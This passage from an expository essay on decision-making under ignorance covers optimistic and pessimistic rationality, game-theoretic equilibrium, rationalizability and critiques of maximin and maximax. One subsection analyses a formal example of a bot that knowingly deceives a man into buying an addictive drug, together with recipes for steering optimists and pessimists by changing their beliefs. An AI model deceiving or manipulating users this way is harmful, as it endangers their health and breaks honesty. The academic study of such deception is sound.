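A computer program constructed the rule in the second part. The paper also gives exact thresholds for rules that can choose several tied winners. No Condorcet-consistent rule of this kind can avoid the paradox once there are 17 voters if they are optimists, or 14 if they are pessimists. These thresholds don't measure how often the paradox happens.

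*The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) estimates how often abstaining helps under the single transferable vote, which with three candidates and one seat is the rule in the worked election. The simulations place voters and candidates along a line, and voters prefer candidates closer to them. One, two or three voters with the same ranking then stay home. With four candidates, the results for voters whose favourite is at one end of the line, and who rank the others in order from that end, were:

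| Voters who stay home | Elections where they do better | Elections where they do worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The voters who rank A, B, C are in the same position, at one end of a line with B in the middle. Abstaining almost never helped voters whose first choice was the second candidate along the line and whose second choice was the candidate at the near end. One such voter did worse by staying home in 1.0% of elections and better in none, to three decimal places. Even for voters at the end of the line, abstaining made no difference in most elections, and they would need to know a lot about the other ballots to tell when it would help.

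## Several agents: equilibrium, shared assumptions and persuasion

A voter deciding whether to stay home takes the other ballots as fixed, but an agent at the crossroads cannot do this, because the other agent chooses at the same moment and may be reasoning in the same way. Lorini therefore uses two notions from game theory, best response and equilibrium, and bases both on what each agent believes and wants.

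### Best response and equilibrium

Roughly, an action is an agent's best response to what the others do if none of her other actions is better, given what they do. In Lorini's version she makes the comparison as an optimist or as a pessimist, and considers only plausible worlds. Let D specify one action for each of the other agents. Then a is an optimistic best response to D if, for every action b,

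"she does b and the others do D" ⪯_opt "she does a and the others do D".

A pessimistic best response uses the pessimistic comparison instead.

A combination of actions, one for each agent, is a subjective Nash equilibrium if each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions. It is subjective because an agent's own plausibility and desirability rankings determine her best responses. Lorini describes it as a qualitative variant of Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which players assign probabilities to what they do not know about one another.

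Suppose both agents at the crossroads consider all four worlds plausible. Each agent's best response is always to do the opposite of the other, so the only equilibria are the two combinations in which exactly one vehicle stops.

Optimists and pessimists have the same best responses here, because each combination of actions occurs in only one world. They could differ if something else were uncertain. Suppose the road may be icy, and a vehicle that tries to stop on ice slides into the other one. If the other agent continues, the first agent could get 1 or 0 by stopping, but gets 0 by continuing. Stopping is then the only best response for an optimist, while both actions are best responses for a pessimist, because both could end in a collision.

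The definition gives a strange result when an agent finds it implausible that the others will do D. The options she compares then have no plausible worlds, so she ranks them equally, and every action is a best response to D. Suppose each vehicle wrongly believes that the other will stop, so both continue and collide. Continuing still counts as a best response to continuing, because neither finds it plausible that the other will continue. The collision is therefore a subjective Nash equilibrium for both optimists and pessimists. Requiring each agent to find the others' actual choices plausible would prevent this.

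### Correct beliefs and equilibrium

Lorini's Proposition 15 assumes more, namely that every agent correctly believes what the others will do. According to the proposition, if all of them are also optimistically rational, the actions they choose form an optimistic subjective Nash equilibrium. The proposition includes a corresponding result for pessimists. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger had proved a similar result for games with complete information, in which the players know one another's preferences.

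The optimistic half is true. Suppose an agent chooses a and correctly believes that the others will do D.

1. Since she is optimistically rational, a is at least as good as each other action b. This is the optimistic half of Proposition 14.
2. Since she believes that the others will do D, they do D in all her plausible worlds. Adding "and the others do D" to an option therefore removes none of its plausible worlds.
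3. So "she does a and the others do D" is at least as good as "she does b and the others do D", which makes a a best response to D.

The same reasoning applies to every agent, so the combination is an equilibrium.

The second step works for pessimists too, but the first does not, because the pessimistic half of Proposition 14 fails when there are three or more actions. Suppose both vehicles at the crossroads can also accelerate. If the other continues, each agent gets 0 from continuing, 1 from stopping and −1 from accelerating. Suppose also that both continue, and each correctly believes that the other will. Both are pessimistically rational, since accelerating would have been worse. But they collide, although each foresaw the collision and could have avoided it by stopping. This is not an equilibrium, because the only best response to continuing is stopping.

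In the original game with two actions, the pessimistic half does hold, because an agent who does not continue must stop.

The pairwise condition restores the first step for every action the agent finds plausible. At the three-action crossroads, each agent must then compare continuing with stopping, so she cannot continue if she believes the other will. Lorini's definition of a pessimistic best response needs a matching change because it also compares a with actions that have no plausible worlds, and a pessimist ranks those actions highest. Once the definition excludes them, the pessimistic half of Proposition 15 is also true.

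### Agents who are unsure of each other

Proposition 15 does not cover agents who have no belief about each other. At the original crossroads, an optimist with no such belief continues and a pessimist stops, so the outcome depends on whether each agent is an optimist or a pessimist.

| The two agents | Result | Ranks | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimists | Both continue and collide | 0 and 0 | No |
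| Two pessimists | Both stop | 1 and 1 | No |
| An optimist and a pessimist | The optimist crosses and the pessimist waits | 2 and 1 | Yes |

Each of the two optimists would have done better to stop, given what the other did, and each of the two pessimists would have done better to continue, though the pessimists lose only time. An optimist paired with a pessimist is in equilibrium even though neither had any belief about the other, so correct beliefs aren't necessary for an equilibrium in this game, but they are enough.

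The agents could get correct beliefs by communicating. In Lorini's model, an agent who trusts a message revises her plausibility ranking. In what he calls conservative revision, she moves the most plausible worlds where the message is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. If the second agent announces that she will stop and the first trusts her, the second stops in all of the first's plausible worlds, so the first continues whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. If the second agent expects this, she does stop, and they reach an equilibrium. But if both announce that they will stop and each trusts the other, both continue and collide.

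### When everyone believes the others are optimists

An agent might instead reason about the other agent's attitude. Suppose an optimist believes that the other agent is also an optimist and that it has no belief about her. She then expects the other agent to continue, so she stops. If the other agent reasons the same way, it also stops, and both agents' expectations are wrong.

Guarino and Ziegler (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance*, study what remains possible when this kind of reasoning continues without end. All the players are optimists, all believe that the others are, all believe that the others believe this, and so on. Game theorists call this common belief in optimism. Guarino and Ziegler study common belief in pessimism in the same way.

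Their players follow maximax or maximin over the actions they think the others might take, so their pessimists must meet a stricter standard than Lorini's.

They prove that each kind of common belief corresponds to a procedure for eliminating actions:

- Common belief in optimism leads to point rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim introduced in 1984. In each round, an action stays only if it is a best reply to some single action of the opponent that is still in the game.
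- Common belief in pessimism leads to a new procedure, which they name Wald rationalizability. In each round, an action stays only if it is a maximin choice for some set of the opponent's remaining actions.

When a player has several opponents, the procedures use combinations of the opponents' actions. Both procedures stop when a round eliminates nothing. In any model of the players' beliefs, the actions they choose under common belief are among those that remain. If the model contains every possible belief, all the remaining actions can occur.

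An optimist may think many of her opponent's actions possible, but her choice is always a best reply to one of them. Suppose a has the highest best case of all her actions, and reaches it when the opponent does b. None of her actions can get her more than this against anything she thinks possible, so none does better than a against b. A pessimist's choice may depend on several of the opponent's actions, because her actions may have their worst cases against different actions of his.

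The following game comes from the paper's preprint, *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance* (2021). One player picks a row and gets the first number, and the other picks a column and gets the second. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

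Point rationalizability takes three rounds:

1. The row player's best reply is Middle against Left or Right, and Top against Centre. Bottom is never a best reply, so it goes. The column player's best reply is Left against Top or Middle, and Centre against Bottom, so Right goes.
2. Centre was a best reply only to Bottom, so it goes.
3. Top was a best reply only to Centre, so it goes.

Middle and Left remain, and the players get 4 and 3.

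Wald rationalizability eliminates much less. The first round eliminates Right, because Centre gives the column player a higher payoff against every row. The row player keeps all three actions, since each has a worst case of 1 if she thinks every column possible. In the second round, Bottom stays because, if she thinks both Left and Centre possible, its worst case is 2, the same as Top's and better than Middle's. Centre stays because it is the best reply to Bottom. Nothing else can be eliminated, so six of the nine combinations remain.

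In every finite game, the actions that remain under point rationalizability also remain under Wald rationalizability, because a player who thinks her opponents can act in only one way makes the same choice as an optimist or as a pessimist. Common belief in pessimism therefore never gives a more precise prediction than common belief in optimism. Pessimists are harder to predict here because the observer does not know their beliefs, and a pessimist has more beliefs that could lead her to different choices. The weakness of Lorini's condition is not the cause. Guarino and Ziegler also show that Wald rationalizability gives the right prediction when players commonly believe only that everyone is either an optimist or a pessimist.

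If the pessimists had to meet only Lorini's weaker condition, such a procedure would eliminate nothing from the game. Even Right would stay, although Centre is always better. If the column player expects Bottom, Right gets him 1 and Left gets him 0, so Right is not his worst action. In general, the procedure would eliminate an action only if every other action did strictly better against everything the opponent might still do. No player could lose more than one action this way.

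At the crossroads, neither procedure eliminates anything, because continuing is the best reply to stopping and stopping is the best reply to continuing. Two vehicles can therefore collide even with common belief in optimism. Each may believe that the other will stop because the other expects it to continue. Both then continue, each having mispredicted the other's action despite correctly believing that the other is optimistic.

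Both procedures can also eliminate a reasonable compromise. In another game from the preprint, Guarino and Ziegler give only the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 |

She plays Top if she is sure of Left and Bottom if she is sure of Right. If she thinks both are possible, an optimist plays Top and a pessimist plays Bottom. Neither ever plays Middle, just as the hiker never took the footbridge under maximax or maximin. A risk-averse player who maximises expected utility could choose Middle for some probabilities of Left and Right, however strong her aversion.

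Some evidence suggests that people in games choose by looking at the best or worst possible outcome of each option. Guarino and Ziegler cite an experiment by Brunner and colleagues (2021), in which players followed maximax or maximin more often than Nash equilibrium. The experiment did not test whether players also reasoned about one another's attitudes.

### Wishful thinking and false beliefs

In 2007, Muhamet Yildiz studied wishful thinkers in games. A wishful thinker expects whichever of the things she considers possible is best for her. Lorini's optimist makes the same choices without changing her beliefs. Yildiz found games in which no combination of actions is compatible with common knowledge that everyone is a wishful thinker. Guarino and Ziegler trace this to Yildiz's use of knowledge instead of belief. What a player knows is always true, so the opponent's actual action must be among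 those she considers possible.

The example is the game economists call the battle of the sexes. In the usual story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers the football. Each gets a payoff of 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at their partner's, and 0 if they go to different places.

Under common belief in optimism, each might go to the other's favourite. She goes to the football because she is certain he will be there, he goes to the opera because he is certain she will be there, and both are wrong. Under common knowledge, this cannot happen. If he is in fact at the opera, she has to consider that possible, and as an optimist she goes to the opera, hoping to get 2. They can still miss each other, because each can go to their own favourite in the hope that the other will give way.

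In some games the same reasoning eliminates every combination. Here is a small one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the players have common knowledge that both are wishful thinkers, and each also knows his or her own action.

1. If he plays Left, she considers Left possible, hopes for 2 and plays Up. So she never plays Down when he plays Left.
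2. Left is worth playing for him only if she might play Down. He knows that she never does so when he plays Left, so he never plays Left.
3. Up is worth playing for her only if he might play Left. She knows he never does, so she always plays Down.
4. Right is worth playing for him only if she might play Up. He knows she never does, so he never plays Right either.

He has no action left, so this common knowledge is impossible. Common belief is possible here, because each of the four actions is a best reply to some action of the other player, and point rationalizability therefore keeps them all. For example, she may play Down while he plays Left, because she is wrongly certain that he will play Right. Point rationalizability leaves each player at least one action in every finite game, so common belief in optimism is always possible in such games.

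Lorini's conditions also allow for mistakes of this kind, since beliefs in his logic can be false.

### Influencing a choice

If agents can have false beliefs about each other and about the results of their actions, someone else can exploit those beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which influences what a person does by changing his beliefs, from regimentation, which does so by adding or removing options.

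Their logic describes choices over time, so one agent can act first and another can respond. They define persuasion and influence as follows:

- One agent persuades another of something if she knows that her action makes him believe it at the next moment.
- One agent influences another to bring something about if she knows that her action has this effect: at the next moment, he brings it about if he is rational.

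In both definitions, the agent's action must guarantee the result whatever anyone else does, and the result must not have been inevitable. An agent can persuade someone either by changing his mind or by maintaining a belief that he would otherwise have lost. Influence has an optimistic and a pessimistic form, depending on which kind of rationality the definition uses.

The paper's Proposition 3 connects the two notions for optimists. Each result is good, neutral or bad for the person concerned. Suppose the persuader convinces him that

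- action a may turn out good, and
- no other action can turn out good.

If she also knows that he will be optimistically rational and able to do *a*, she influences him to do *a*. The best plausible result of *a* is good, and the best plausible result of anything else is at most neutral, so *a* is his only rational choice.

However, the proposition needs one more assumption. If a is his only option, she may still change his beliefs about how it will turn out, but he was going to do it anyway, so by the paper's definition she has not influenced him. The gap in the proof is the step from his new belief, which was not inevitable, to his choice, which may have been. The result holds if one adds that he might rationally have chosen otherwise without her.

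### The bot and the pills

In the running example of Bonnet and colleagues, John has back pain and looks for advice on medical websites. A bot sends him a message offering a drug at a fair price. According to the message, the drug will remove all his pain, and he can take it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John buys it and starts taking it. In the formal model, the bot knows that the drug is addictive. (The paper uses words like "knows" for artificial agents as a convenient shorthand.)

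For John, a good result is being free of pain and not addicted. After the message, he believes that only the drug will end his pain and that it will not make him an addict, so taking it is the only action he thinks can have a good result. The bot also knows that John will be optimistically rational, so it influences him to take the drug.

The bot also deceives John, because it persuades him of something it believes is false. Bonnet and colleagues call a deception malevolent if the deceiver believes the false belief will be bad for the other person, benevolent if the deceiver believes it will be good for them, and reckless if the deceiver does not know which. The bot's deception is malevolent, because it knows that addiction is bad for John. Persuading someone of a claim without knowing whether it is true is not deception in this sense. The paper calls this persuading by smooth-talking.

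The bot's promise is so strong that it would persuade even a pessimist, though a more cautious message would not. In the table, John's present condition, pain without addiction, counts as neutral.

| What John believes about the drug | Taking it | Going without | An optimist | A pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will cure him and is safe | Good | Neutral | Takes it | Takes it |
| It may cure him, or it may make him an addict | Good or bad | Neutral | Takes it | Goes without |

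A seller could therefore admit that the drug may be addictive and still sell it to an optimist who believes that nothing else could cure him.

When John's wife Ann hides the pills, she does not have to change his belief that they would cure him. He can now only go without them, so by the paper's definition she influences him too. Unlike the bot, she does not need to know how he compares his options.

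### Steering a pessimist

Bonnet and colleagues give the corresponding recipe for pessimists in one sentence, without a proof. The persuader convinces the other person that action a cannot turn out badly, while every other action could. This works under their definition of pessimistic rationality, which amounts to maximin, because the worst plausible result of a is then neutral or good, while that of every other action is bad.

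To steer an optimist away from nine alternatives, a persuader has to convince him that none of them can turn out well, whereas she only has to convince a pessimist that each of them might turn out badly. It is usually easier to convince someone that a thing might happen than that it cannot, so a pessimist with many options may be easier to steer. But the persuader also has to convince the pessimist that her preferred action is safe, while the optimist only needs to think that it might turn out well.

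The pessimistic recipe does not work under Lorini's weaker condition. Suppose John can take the drug, see a doctor or do nothing, and a seller wants him to take the drug.

| What could turn out badly, according to the seller | Maximin allows | The weaker condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a doctor and doing nothing | Taking the drug | All three |
| Only seeing a doctor | Taking the drug or doing nothing | Taking the drug or doing nothing |

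The second row assumes that the worst result is neutral both for taking the drug and for doing nothing. If John fears both alternatives equally, they tie for the worst result, and the weaker condition excludes neither. The seller achieves more by warning him about only one of them, but John may still choose the other. The condition never excludes more than one action, so a persuader cannot force a choice among three actions just by changing beliefs.

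She can do it if she also removes an option. If John cannot get to a doctor, he has only two actions left, and the weaker condition agrees with maximin. If she then convinces him that doing nothing could turn out badly and that taking the drug could not, taking the drug is the only choice left to him.

John doesn't benefit from this resistance to persuasion. He can ignore the seller's warnings only because the condition lets him choose an action that, as far as he believes, could turn out worse than another. An optimist lacks this freedom because Lorini's optimistic condition is the same as maximax, so the optimistic recipe works on her no matter how many actions she has.

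### Changing what an agent wants

In the model of Bonnet and colleagues, actions never change what anyone wants. Lorini's logic allows desires to change, and he gives an example at the crossroads. The first agent learns that the other vehicle is an ambulance taking a patient to hospital, and begins to care about whether it loses time. Lorini calls this a radical revision of her desires. She now ranks every world where the ambulance loses no time above every world where it does, and keeps her old ranking within each group.

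The ambulance avoids losing time only if it continues while she stops, so this world moves to the top. Her new ranking is:

| | Ambulance continues | Ambulance stops |
|---|---|---|
| She continues | 0 | 2 |
| She stops | 3 | 1 |

If she has no belief about what the ambulance will do, she must now stop even if she is an optimist, because the best result requires her to stop. An optimistic ambulance driver with no belief about what she will do continues, so two optimists who would have collided before are now in equilibrium.

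This change alone does not help two pessimists. She still stops, and an ambulance with no belief about her also stops, because it still considers a collision possible. But Lorini assumes that such revisions are common knowledge. If the ambulance also believes that she is rational and that she has no belief about what it will do, it can work out that she will stop, so it continues whether it is an optimist or a pessimist.

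## Whether judging by extremes is reasonable

Lorini's optimists and pessimists judge each option by a single plausible outcome and ignore the rest. One argument that such agents are rational has three premises:

1. The agent has no probabilities that she could use.
2. Without probabilities, only the best and worst outcomes of an action matter.
3. She may decide by just one of these two outcomes.

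If all three are true, they support maximax and maximin, and therefore optimistic rationality and the pairwise condition. They do not support Lorini's own pessimistic condition, which can allow a strictly dominated choice.

### Can an agent lack probabilities?

Many Bayesians think judging by extremes is unreasonable. Following Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, they take probabilities to measure an agent's degrees of belief, so she can have them without any statistics. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, at least vague ones, because he thinks there is no good way to choose without them. Suppose a man and a woman find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and neither knows what is in it. He offers her a bet in which she pays him a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green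 ink, and he pays her a million pounds if it doesn't. Under maximin, she should refuse, because she might lose a penny.

Another Bayesian argument is that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. Helzner (2011), in *Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory*, points out that this argument depends on its assumptions and that people have adapted it to support rival views. The usual version assumes that for every bet there is a price at which the agent would take either side. The agent who would buy a rain ticket only below $3 and sell one only above $6 has no such price.

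Savage's theorem doesn't supply the missing numbers either. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, imagine a decision maker who is considering a climate policy and accepts Savage's axioms. She learns from them that she should have a probability for the Earth warming by at least two degrees in the next five years, but not what it should be. They think it is more rational for someone without information to stay silent than to pretend to know.

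She could follow Laplace's rule, which gives every circumstance the same probability and then maximises expected utility. But the result depends on how she divides up the circumstances. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives this example, in which the numbers are utilities:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | 2 |
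| Action B | 1 | 7 |

With equal probabilities, A's expected utility is 5 and B's is 4. If she splits circumstance 2 into two versions with the same results, each of the three circumstances has probability 1/3. A's expected utility is now (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and B's is (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so under the rule she should choose B.

So it is reasonable to think that agents sometimes have no probabilities worth using, but the bag is not such a case. Anyone who understands the bet knows that the tetrahedron is extremely unlikely to be in the bag. Lorini's agents can account for this without probabilities, because they rank worlds by plausibility. If the agent finds the tetrahedron less plausible than its absence, she wins the million in every plausible world where she accepts, so even a pessimist must accept.

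### Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem

The main support for the claim that only the best and worst outcomes matter comes from Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, who set out to characterise complete ignorance. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states their theorem for rules that select the acceptable actions from any finite list. It has five conditions:

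- Contraction, or property alpha: an acceptable action stays acceptable when others are removed from the list.
- Expansion: if two actions are both acceptable in a shorter list, then in a longer list either both are acceptable or neither is.
- Dominance: if an action is acceptable, so is any available action that does at least as well in every circumstance.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which circumstance has which label.
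- Splitting: dividing a circumstance into several in which every available action has the same result as before makes no difference.

A rule satisfies all five conditions if and only if it ranks actions by their best result M and worst result m and selects the highest-ranked. The ranking must place (M₁, m₁) at least as high as (M₂, m₂) whenever M₁ ≥ M₂ and m₁ ≥ m₂. Maskin shows that the theorem still holds when an agent can only rank outcomes, so it applies to agents like Lorini's. Maximax and maximin satisfy all five, but Lorini's pessimistic condition violates contraction.

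Maskin holds that splitting expresses complete ignorance better than the other conditions do. The hiker could split "river high" into "river high, heron on the bank" and "river high, no heron". If she had a probability for a high river, she would have to divide it between the two. Since she has none, two columns for a high river count for no more than one column would.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* has a short proof that only the extremes matter under conditions of this kind. With two results, 0 and 4, it goes as follows:

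1. Suppose one action gives 0 and 4 in two circumstances, and another gives 4 and 0. By symmetry they are equally good.
2. Split the first circumstance. The actions now give (0, 0, 4) and (4, 4, 0), and are still equally good.
3. By symmetry, (4, 4, 0) is as good as (0, 4, 4). So (0, 0, 4) is as good as (0, 4, 4).
4. By dominance, an action that gives (0, n, 4), with n anywhere between 0 and 4, ranks between these two and is therefore as good as both.

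### One bad case in a thousand

Suppose there are a thousand circumstances. Action A gives 0 in the first and 100 in the other 999. Action B gives 100 in the last and 0 in the other 999. The theorem implies that A and B are equally good, which seems absurd.

A defender can reply that if the agent knows the circumstances are equally likely, as in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, she has probabilities and should use them. If she does not know this, she cannot infer anything from there being 999 circumstances, because she could have described the same possibilities in less detail and counted fewer.

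This reply explains why she should not count circumstances, but she doesn't need to count them to see that A is better. A does at least as well as B in every circumstance, and better in all except the first and the last, so B is weakly dominated.

Gustafsson proves that strengthening the dominance condition to exclude such ties makes the conditions inconsistent. He uses three actions:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
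|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X gives the same result in circumstances 2 and 3, and so does Y. If these were a single circumstance, X would give (2, 1) and Y would give (1, 2), which are equally good by symmetry. Splitting that circumstance in two does not change this. Y and Z are also equally good by symmetry, because exchanging circumstances 1 and 3 turns one into the other. So X and Z are equally good, although Z weakly dominates X.

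Gustafsson gives up splitting, and concludes that every plausible rule for choice under ignorance depends on how one divides the circumstances. To settle which division is correct, he suggests distinguishing two circumstances whenever some possible action, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. Schwarz objects that this division may lead to bad predictions. After seeing a thousand black ravens, an agent who gave equal probabilities to such finely divided circumstances would bet that the next raven is not black, because there are more ways for it not to be black.

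### Breaking ties

A pessimist could instead keep maximin and add a way to break ties. Under leximin, she compares the worst results of two actions, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on. Z's results in ascending order are 1, 2, 2 and X's are 1, 1, 2, so she prefers Z.

But leximin violates splitting. Suppose one action gives (0, 4) and another gives (3, 0). The first wins because their worst results are equal and 4 is better than 3. If the agent splits the first circumstance in two, the actions give (0, 0, 4) and (3, 3, 0), and the second wins because its second-worst result is 3 instead of 0.

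The protective criterion avoids this problem. To compare two actions, a pessimist ignores every circumstance in which they do equally well and compares the worst results in the rest. For X and Z, only circumstance 2 is left, so Z is better. But she still finds X as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, so "equally good" is not transitive, though "better than" is. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, show that only three criteria satisfy splitting, strong dominance and three other conditions, one of which is that "better than" is transitive. The criteria are the protective criterion, its optimistic counterpart, which they call hazardous, and a neutral criterion that combines the two.

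This is a good reply to the objection about dominance. When X, Y and Z are all available, the agent may choose Y or Z but not X. She would be indifferent between X and Y if Z were unavailable, but that does no obvious harm.

However, breaking ties does not help an agent who has to choose between A and an action that gives 1 in every circumstance. Under maximin, leximin and the protective criterion, she should take the guaranteed 1, because A gives 0 in one circumstance.

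### Can one extreme settle the matter?

Harsanyi (1975) made this kind of objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had people use maximin to choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In Harsanyi's example, someone living in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, she has to fly, with a very small probability that the plane will crash.

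| | Plane would crash | Plane would not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Under maximin she has to stay in New York, however improbable the crash is and however much she wants the other job. Harsanyi says that, for the same reason, a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks it is extremely irrational to let the possibility of a disaster determine one's behaviour however small its probability. He grants that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where it leads to about the same results as maximising expected utility.

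Maximax has the opposite fault. It requires the New Yorker to fly to Chicago for a slightly better job, even if she already has a good one and the plane is almost certain to crash.

In both cases the agent has a fair idea of the probabilities, so a defender of either rule can say that the rule was never meant for agents like her. That reply limits the rules to agents who have no idea of the probabilities, and they have less reason to call the verdicts absurd. If the agent had no idea whether planes usually crash, staying in New York would look sensible.

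Even then, it is not clear why she should consider only one extreme. Hurwicz's weighted average, wM + (1 − w)m, counts both, with weight w on the best result. Suppose death counts as 0, the poor job as 40 and the excellent job as 100. The New York job then scores 40 and the Chicago job 100w, so she should fly if w is above 0.4 and stay if it is below. If death counts as −1,000 instead, the Chicago job scores 1,100w − 1,000, and she should fly only if w is above about 0.95.

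This is less extreme than maximax or maximin, but it does not answer Harsanyi's objection, because the crash has the same weight, 1 − w, whether the plane is new or falling apart. The agent also has to know how much worse death is than a poor job, and Lorini's agents know only that it is worse. A weakly dominated action can still tie with the action that dominates it. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) removes these ties by ordering the results from worst to best and giving each one a weight. If all the weights are above zero, an action scores higher than any action it weakly dominates. But this method also requires numerical utilities, and the scores depend on how the agent divides the circumstances.

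An agent who can only rank outcomes can still consider both the worst and the best results. For example, she could reject any action whose worst result is below some level, then choose the remaining action with the best possible result. If the hiker sets the level at 1, she rejects the ford and takes the footbridge, because the footbridge could get her 3 and the road only 2. If she chooses by worst result whenever no action's worst result reaches the level, her rule satisfies all five of Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions.

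Their theorem therefore gives no reason to consider only one extreme. Maskin also presents a theorem by John Milnor that does single out maximin, but it needs further conditions, including convexity. Convexity requires that if two actions are acceptable, so is any action whose utility is halfway between theirs in every circumstance. Suppose one action gives (4, 0) and another gives (0, 4). An action halfway between them gives (2, 2), which a pessimist likes better than either and an optimist likes less. Convexity therefore assumes some of the caution it is supposed to justify. An agent without probabilities may be cautious or bold, but her ignorance doesn't require her to be either.

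### The cut-off at plausible worlds

Harsanyi's example does not count against Lorini's version of pessimism. If the pessimist finds a crash on the flight to Chicago less plausible than a safe flight, none of the worlds she considers plausible contains a crash, so she must take the excellent job.

But Lorini's pessimist would also fly if she found a crash only slightly less plausible than a safe flight, even to get a slightly better job. At the crossroads, a pessimist with no belief about the other vehicle has to stop, but once she finds it even a little less plausible that the other will continue, she has to continue no matter how many people a collision would kill, which is not cautious. Harsanyi complained that a disaster determines a maximin agent's choice however improbable it is. For Lorini's pessimist, a disaster either determines her choice or has no influence on it, and a tiny change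 in plausibility can switch between the two.

Whether judging by extremes is reasonable depends largely on what plausibility means. Suppose an agent ranked worlds by their probability, which Lorini does not require. A loaded die shows six with probability 0.20 and each other number with probability 0.16. If she distinguishes worlds by the number that comes up, six comes up in all her most plausible worlds. She must then bet her house on six for any gain, however small, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist, although she will lose with probability 0.80. If she distinguishes only "six" from "not six", she must refuse, because "not six" is more probable. Considering only the most plausible worlds is easier to defend if she has good reason to expect those worlds and the rest are much less plausible. But Lorini's ranking only orders worlds, so it cannot represent how much less plausible one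 world is than another.

Lorini could have used the comparisons over the whole information set instead, but then an agent's choices would be affected by her knowledge and not by her beliefs. A pessimist would consider every disaster she could not rule out, and Harsanyi's objection would apply again. At the crossroads, a pessimist would always stop and an optimist would always continue, so two optimists would collide even if they correctly predicted each other.

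As a compromise, the agent could consider the two or three highest levels of plausibility. But she would have to decide how many levels to include, and a sensible answer depends on how bad the less plausible outcomes are. She would therefore have to weigh plausibility against desirability, which the method Perny describes was meant to avoid.

She could avoid some pointless risks without weighing if she used less plausible worlds only to break ties. If two actions have the same results in every plausible world, but only one of them could end in disaster in a less plausible world, she would choose the other. This would not stop the pessimist at the crossroads from risking a collision to save a little time, because continuing and stopping do not tie in her plausible worlds.

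### Dominance as the only requirement

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, thinks that theorists ask too much of an agent without probabilities. She wants to do well in the choice she actually faces, and he sees no reason for her to care whether it is consistent with choices she might have made from other lists. On this view, Lorini's pessimist is not at fault merely for violating contraction.

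Manski requires only that such an agent not choose a weakly dominated action. If an action is not weakly dominated, she knows of no other that is sure to improve on it, and he considers it rational to choose that action. He accepts maximising expected utility as one method among several. He would not call someone irrational even for ignoring probabilities she had and using maximin instead, although he advises agents to use the probabilities they have.

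One of Manski's examples is a farmer who can plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. Each crop costs 1 to grow. Corn yields between 0 and 1 units and sells for between 2 and 4 per unit. Soy yields between 0.5 and 1 and sells for between 2 and 3. He also gives probabilities for the yields, but the ranges are enough here.

| | Lowest profit | Highest profit |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | −1 | 3 |
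| Soy | 0 | 2 |
| Fallow | 0 | 0 |

Maximax requires planting corn. Maximin allows planting soy or leaving the land fallow, because the lowest profit from either is 0. But soy never earns less than fallow land and usually earns more, so Manski's test excludes leaving the land fallow.

None of the conditions studied here passes this test as it stands. The table assumes that the agent's beliefs about the circumstances do not depend on what she does.

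| Condition | Excludes every strictly dominated action? | Excludes every weakly dominated action? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rationality, equivalent to maximax | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic rationality with two actions | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic rationality with three or more actions | No | No |
| Pairwise condition for a pessimist, equivalent to maximin | Yes | No |

Ignoring less plausible worlds also causes failures. An action may tie with another in every plausible circumstance but risk disaster in a less plausible one. It is then weakly dominated over the whole information set, yet both an optimist and a pessimist may choose it.

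Manski proposes discarding dominated actions first and then applying a rule such as maximin to the rest. Maximax and maximin pass when applied this way. Lorini's pessimistic condition should instead be applied to the original list, alongside the dominance test. If dominated actions were discarded first, only the 2 box would remain of the three boxes, and the condition would forbid choosing it, because it forbids an agent's only action.

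However, the test is lenient. If the agent at the crossroads is unsure what the other vehicle will do, neither continuing nor stopping is weakly dominated, so Manski would accept either choice from an optimist or a pessimist. His account permits judging by extremes but gives no reason to do so.

### Choices that others can and cannot fault

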